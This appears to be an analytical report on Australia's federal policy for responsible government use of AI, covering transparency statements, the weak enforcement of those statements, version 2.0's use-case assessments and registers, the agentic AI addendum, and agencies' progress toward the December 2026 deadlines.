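The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published a central list, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, in March 2026, about a month after the study's release. The study had recommended such a list, but the DTA did not give that as its reason for publishing one. The list separates mandatory statements from voluntary ones, so the public can now see which agencies the DTA considers bound by the policy. The Net Zero Economy Authority and the Australian Skills Quality Authority now appear among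 the mandatory ones, and the health agency that closed in 2014 is no longer listed.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced that all 94 bound agencies had published their statements, as had 20 others that did so voluntarily. Lauren Mills, who was acting in Poole's position, said that the statements "were always intended to be living documents". Mills added that the DTA was exploring how to make sure agencies kept them up to date, and that briefings for accountable officials had focused on improving the statements' quality.

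The list largely solves the problem of finding statements, but it doesn't directly address their content. The DTA "does not validate or endorse individual statements" and leaves their accuracy to each agency, so an agency can be listed even if its statement omits something the standard requires.

An independent tracker run by the Cybernetic Studio at the Australian National University gives similar totals. In June 2026 its *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* showed that 112 of 126 agencies had published a statement, 3 had not and 11 were exempt. The three may not be in breach, because the classification is a best-effort reading of each agency's obligations, according to the studio's *About this tracker*. The tracker is more valuable as a record of changes, because it saves a copy of every statement daily and the DTA's list keeps no history. It had logged 436 changes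 since 11 November 2025, so at least some agencies were revising their statements.

### No penalty for a breach

Neither the policy nor the standard sets any consequence for an agency that fails to comply, and the courts are unlikely to impose one. Weatherall and colleagues note that in judicial review, where a court decides whether a government body has acted lawfully, judges have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a policy, as opposed to legislation. Someone who suspected that an agency had left an important system out of its statement probably could not make the agency publish a better one.

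Bello y Villarino and colleagues called the duty "binding in theory but toothless in practice". They cited the United States, where an agency that fails to assess and register its AI systems must stop using them. They also cited Britain, where many departments failed to use a mandatory register, so making a duty compulsory does not guarantee compliance.

The number of agencies that had published a statement rose from 55 at the deadline to all 94 by March 2026 without any penalty, which suggests that reminders and bad publicity can get agencies to publish. They have done less to improve the content of the statements, where failures are harder to see and nobody is responsible for finding them. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that the DTA carry out a minimal check of each statement and note publicly when one may fall short. This seems the most practical of their proposals, and it would need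 no new law.

One related duty will be law from 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will begin requiring many agencies to publish information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies. It is narrower in one respect, because much government AI does not make decisions.

Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit had raised the question of enforcement early in 2025. In *Report 510*, subtitled "Proceed with caution", the committee warned that AI would soon outpace the government's ability to govern it. The report's chapter on AI in the public service mentions the DTA's policy as one of several measures following the Copilot trial. None of the committee's four recommendations names the policy, but its call for a working group on mandatory rules suggests that members did not think the existing policy was enough.

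The committee also wanted the annual staff census to include questions about which AI public servants used and for what. The answers could have been used to check what agencies published. It also recommended a permanent joint committee on AI, set up by law, whose approval the government would need for any new or amended rules on public sector use (Parliament of Australia). That requirement would presumably have covered the DTA's policy.

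The DTA's chief executive, Chris Fechner, said at one of the inquiry's hearings that a very large number of AI projects would arrive in a short time. He also said the DTA would require departments to report their use of AI tools, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Govt agencies urged to consider the cost of AI failures*. Version 1.1 required such reports only for high-risk uses. In October 2025, about eight months after the committee reported, its *Government Response* page still listed no reply.

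## The December 2025 revision and Poole's case for it

Version 2.0 kept version 1.1's agency-wide duties and added duties for individual uses of AI. Agencies must check each new use against five criteria. If a use meets any of them, the agency must give it an owner, enter it in a register and assess its likely effects before deployment. The DTA prepared for these changes over 15 months with a pilot, a technical standard and a plan for the whole APS.

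### The steps to version 2.0

The Digital Transformation Agency (2024) announced its next steps on 2 September 2024, the day after version 1.1 took effect. It planned to pilot an AI assurance framework for the rest of the year, to test how government could identify, evaluate and manage higher-risk uses of AI. It also planned to publish a training module on AI fundamentals and to develop technical standards with a cross-government working group until mid-2025. Version 2.0 later made risk assessment and basic training compulsory but left the technical standard voluntary.

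The DTA released that standard on 31 July 2025. According to GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* (2025), the standard covers AI systems from design and testing through operation to retirement, whether agencies buy or build them. In the Digital Transformation Agency's release (2025), Poole said the DTA had tried to make Australia a leader in safe and responsible adoption "without stifling adoption". Poole also said the standard would fit into what agencies already did and was not about adding processes. Agencies could choose whether to use the standard at the time, which made that promise easier to keep.

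In a speech two weeks later, Poole (2025) borrowed a metaphor from Liming Zhu of CSIRO's Data61, that brakes help people go faster. Poole also reported on a DTA survey of accountable officials at 80 agencies. Most agencies were trying out AI tools and training staff, but some had not started. Smaller agencies reported gaps in skills, resources and funding, and concerns about privacy and legal complexity. Clear rules can ease the legal concerns, but they don't provide staff or money, and agencies need both to meet each new duty.

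Gallagher announced the APS AI Plan on 12 November 2025. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, lists 15 initiatives, starting with an update to the policy and a committee to review high-risk uses. The plan came with $225.2 million over four years, including $166.4 million for GovAI, a shared platform with a chat assistant for public servants. The DTA's share was $7.7 million, about 3 per cent, for governance and the committee, though such work will always cost less than a computing platform.

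Under the plan, each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer, a senior executive who promotes adoption, by 30 June 2026. Accountable officials kept responsibility for governance and oversight. By 22 May, 37 of the 104 non-corporate entities had notified the department of an appointment.

Meanwhile the government dropped its proposed guardrails for the wider economy, which Husic had presented in 2024 as a companion to the policy. It also dropped a planned AI advisory body. Information Age reported that the industry department had spent $188,337 and 15 months on the selection process, narrowing 275 applicants to 12, before the government abandoned the body in late 2025 in favour of an AI Safety Institute. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, described the body as a way to help public service agencies adopt AI, and reported its cancellation alongside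 the agencies' poor transparency record. The two are only loosely connected, since Husic had announced the body together with the expert panel on economy-wide guardrails. The body never began work, so scrapping it did not weaken the DTA's policy.

### What version 2.0 requires

Version 2.0 binds the same kinds of agencies as before and keeps the OECD definition of AI, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). Its new headings are "strategy and oversight", "preparedness and operations" and "AI use case impact assessment". Each covers mandatory requirements, and the new headings describe the duties under them better than the old ones did.

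The policy's scope criteria appear with its definitions in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* and the two appendices that follow it. A use case is in scope if any of these apply:

- Its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
- It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of them.
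- The public may interact with it directly, or feel a significant effect from it, without human review.
- Its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified information.
- The DTA directs that it is an elevated-risk use.

The fourth criterion probably covers the most uses, because so much government work involves personal records. The fifth gives the DTA a small power of direction, even though its role is mostly advisory.

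The policy excludes incidental uses that meet none of the criteria, such as a grammar checker in ordinary office software. It also excludes early experiments, as long as they do not commit the agency to a use or design, risk harming anyone, or create or worsen privacy or security risks. For a general-purpose product such as Copilot, an agency can either treat the whole product as one use case and govern it at the level its riskiest use requires, or handle each use separately.

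Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* requirements, agencies must give every in-scope use case an accountable owner and an entry in an internal register, which they must share with the DTA every six months. The DTA should therefore learn about medium- and low-risk uses as well as high-risk ones. Agencies do not have to publish the register.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires an agency to start assessing an in-scope use at the design stage, and to finish the assessment and apply any agreed safeguards before deployment. The agency may use the DTA's impact assessment tool or an equivalent process of its own, if that process produces the same or a higher risk rating.

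The tool has 12 sections. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells staff to define the problem, consider solutions without AI and identify who may be affected. Staff then rate the likelihood and consequence of each listed category of risk. The list closes a gap in version 1.1, which let agencies choose which risks to consider. Later sections cover fairness, safety, privacy, transparency, human values, accountability and how people can contest an outcome.

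The first rating is for inherent risk, the risk with only existing or standard controls in place. If it is medium, the agency should consider oversight by a board or senior executive. If it is high, that oversight is compulsory, and the accountable official must receive the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the residual risks. Once the agency decides to deploy a high-risk use, it must report the use to the DTA and review it at least every 12 months. Because these duties depend on inherent risk, an agency can't avoid them by promising new safeguards.

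The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* requirements apply to each agency as a whole. Staff and the public must have ways to report AI safety concerns, and a governance body or senior executive must oversee the response to incidents. All staff must complete training on responsible use. Agencies "should" provide further training as required for those who buy or build AI.

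| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | Develop a strategic position on AI adoption |
| 15 December 2026 | Set up incident and reporting processes, introduce compulsory training, create the register, name use-case owners and begin assessing new uses |
| 30 April 2027 | Check existing uses not yet assessed and apply the relevant requirements |

These dates apparently allow an agency to deploy a new system in October 2026 without an assessment and wait until April 2027 to carry one out. The policy recommends that agencies act sooner where practicable but does not require it.

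### A benefit-claims model under each version

Suppose a welfare agency plans to use a model that reads benefit claims, including medical letters and income records, and writes a short summary of each. An officer reads the summary and decides the claim.

Under version 1.1, the agency's transparency statement would have had to cover the broad categories that applied, perhaps workplace productivity and service delivery, but would not have had to mention the model. The agency would have had to notify the DTA only if it had identified the use as high-risk. No one would have needed to own the model, register it or assess it.

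Under version 2.0, the agency must check the model against the criteria while still working out its requirements, and record the result. The model is in scope because it uses personal information. It probably also materially influences decisions, since an officer with a long queue may rely on the summary and rarely open the original documents. The agency therefore has to name an owner, register the model and complete an impact assessment before deployment.

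One likely risk is that the model leaves out something important, as a model did in the corporate regulator's 2024 test of summaries. The rating may then depend on whether the agency counts the officer's review as an existing control. If it does, the inherent risk may be rated medium. If it assumes that officers will mostly trust the summaries, the risk may be rated high, which requires senior oversight, the report to the DTA and yearly reviews. The guidance seems to allow both readings, although the second is more realistic in a busy office.

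After deployment, the agency must monitor the model. If the agency later lets the model recommend whether to grant a claim, that is a material change, and the agency must update the assessment. But if the supplier changes the underlying model, the policy says only that the agency "should" monitor the change, even though the summaries could get worse without the agency changing anything.

Version 2.0's definition of an incident is less helpful here. It covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, harm from breaches of legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Wrongly losing a payment because a summary left out a medical letter does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Agencies may add their own types of incident, and an agency that pays benefits would be wise to add this one.

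The Department of Veterans' Affairs has real tools much like this model. The notes in *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, a page of the APS AI Tracker, which uses an AI model to summarise changes to agencies' transparency statements, describe software that analyses the text of claims, an email tool that extracts information for claims triage, and a voluntary pilot of a tool that reads claim documents. In October 2026 the department strengthened its earlier wording to rule out using AI to make decisions at all. Even with that promise, the tools would still be in scope under version 2.0 if they use personal information or materially influence staff decisions.

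### Poole's case for the revision

Poole gave the main reasons in an announcement by the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) on 12 January. Poole said the update "strengthens the guardrails that enable agencies to safely innovate" and that governance and capability "must advance together to be effective in practice". Poole also argued that governing individual use cases would help agencies find and manage risks early.

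The point about finding risks early has the best support in the policy's design. An agency that has to assess a system before deployment can still easily change or drop it, and version 1.1 required no such check. The link between governance and skills is also sensible, because the quality of an impact assessment depends on the judgement of the people who complete it. But the compulsory training covers responsible use in general, which may not prepare someone to judge how often a model will omit a medical letter.

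The claim that guardrails help agencies innovate is harder to assess. In April 2026, Poole (2026) told a governance summit that the frameworks exist "to give us confidence to explore, not permission to stand still". Poole thought much of the hesitation over AI came from uncertainty about where to start rather than a lack of ability. If so, a clear procedure could help, but Poole offered no evidence that agencies with stronger governance had adopted AI faster. In August, Poole (2026) added that governance should "make the safe path the easy path", because when it is slow or remote from real work, people find workarounds, some of them risky and hidden from the organisation. Whether guardrails help agencies innovate therefore depends on how quickly an agency can complete its assessments, as well as on how thorough they are.

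Poole's most concrete argument in April was about ownership. In Poole's example, an AI model helps compliance staff sort referrals and suggests risk ratings, but case data sits in several systems with inconsistent definitions. It is also unclear who signs off the model, who changes the risk rules and who audits the outcomes. Similar cases can then get different treatment, and if someone challenges a decision, the agency may struggle to work out what led to it or who is accountable.

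Version 2.0 deals with part of this problem. Each in-scope use now has an owner, so there is someone to ask, but naming an owner does not fix inconsistent data. The impact assessment guidance also suggests recording who monitors a system and who can stop it, but says this is not meant to create new required roles.

By July, Poole was talking more about evidence. In a speech to the chairs of agencies' audit committees, Poole (2026) warned that agencies can buy capable systems from suppliers but cannot hand over public responsibility for using them. Poole cited an audit that found the tax office's AI governance only partly effective, although Poole thought the office was ahead of most agencies. Poole took this to show that an agency can have a framework without evidence that it works. Poole said that a single check before deployment would not be enough, and that committees needed an up-to-date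 view of which AI tools staff were using and who owned the risk.

The strategic position was the first of version 2.0's new duties to fall due, and Poole presented it as something these committees could test. If any agency could have written it, it probably didn't include enough about the agency it came from. This test is useful because so many agencies had copied the DTA's model transparency statement.

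### AI agents and the review committee

The April speech also covered AI agents, systems that can start tasks and act for someone within set limits. Poole said they raise a question of delegation: who or what may act, on whose behalf and under what conditions. In July, Poole gave the example of a purchasing agent with access to contracts and authority to make payments. An attacker who compromised a less protected tool connected to the agent might inherit the agent's permissions, and the audit log would show only a trusted agent doing what it was allowed to do.

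In April Poole said the DTA was planning an addendum on agents to its technical standard, and the agency published the addendum on 4 June (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). According to the DTA's *Introduction*, agencies should build approval points into an agent's work, limit what it remembers, test it against hostile inputs and be able to shut it down quickly. Agents may run autonomously while people watch and intervene when needed, and should keep records that people can audit. These controls would help with Poole's purchasing example, particularly the limits on the tools an agent can use and on what it can do without approval.

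It is less clear whether the addendum is binding. One of its criteria uses "must" for assigning human accountability for agents' decisions, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle*. But the same agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* calls the addendum best-practice guidance that agencies are "expected to apply", and version 2.0 of the policy strongly recommends, but does not require, the standard that the addendum extends. An agent that meets any of the policy's five criteria is still subject to the policy's binding duties.

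The other main addition was the AI Review Committee, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 22 June. It advises agencies on new uses of AI that remain high-risk after safeguards, and on others that an agency considers especially sensitive, complex or novel. It can also review serious incidents after an agency has finished its own response. Its six members all come from government and include the privacy commissioner and the head of the AI Safety Institute. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* had reported that Gallagher consulted large companies about AI but would choose the members from within the APS.

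The committee's advice is not binding, and Poole stressed that it would not replace agencies' accountability. An agency's ratings also affect which cases reach the committee. If the welfare agency first rated its claims model high-risk, then medium-risk after adding spot checks, it would have to report the model to the DTA. It would need the committee's advice only if it considered the use especially sensitive, complex or novel.

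The committee has since met. By the start of December 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency had also issued new guidance on designing and governing AI systems, but it had not announced a newer version of the policy.

### Agencies' progress by December 2026

Ten days before the 15 December deadline, there is little public evidence about agencies' progress. Agencies do not have to publish their registers or strategic positions, so outsiders mostly depend on what agencies mention in their transparency statements.

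The Department of Social Services' January 2026 statement listed the policy's requirements in a table and marked most as in development, with due dates running to December, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The tracker's *Department of Education* shows that by April the education department had a use-case register and compulsory yearly training, but its AI strategy was still in development. The Australian Digital Health Agency added a chief AI officer to its statement in October, working alongside its accountable official, according to the tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*.

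Some agencies reported stronger internal governance but became less specific in public. When the education department announced its register, it removed its examples of how it used AI and its promise that the public would not deal with a chatbot. The media regulator rewrote its statement for version 2.0 in June and stopped naming the position of its accountable official, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*. It also replaced a commitment not to plan AI for services that might significantly affect the public with a narrower statement that it does not currently use AI in direct dealings with them. Veterans' Affairs, by contrast, disclosed several new tools. These few statements can't show which pattern is more common, but they do show that an agency can improve its internal records without improving its public statements.

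Training figures are also incomplete. The Department of Finance reports that over 19,000 APS staff completed the AI fundamentals course between July 2025 and March 2026, but agencies may also use their own training.

The Privacy Act's duty on automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026, five days before the policy's deadline. It applies to decisions that use personal information and could significantly affect people's rights or interests, whether a computer program makes the decision alone or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. Agencies must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved.

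The welfare agency would therefore have to work out whether its summaries are that closely related to the officer's decision. If officers usually decide from the summary without opening the claim, the agency would find it hard to deny that the two are that closely related.
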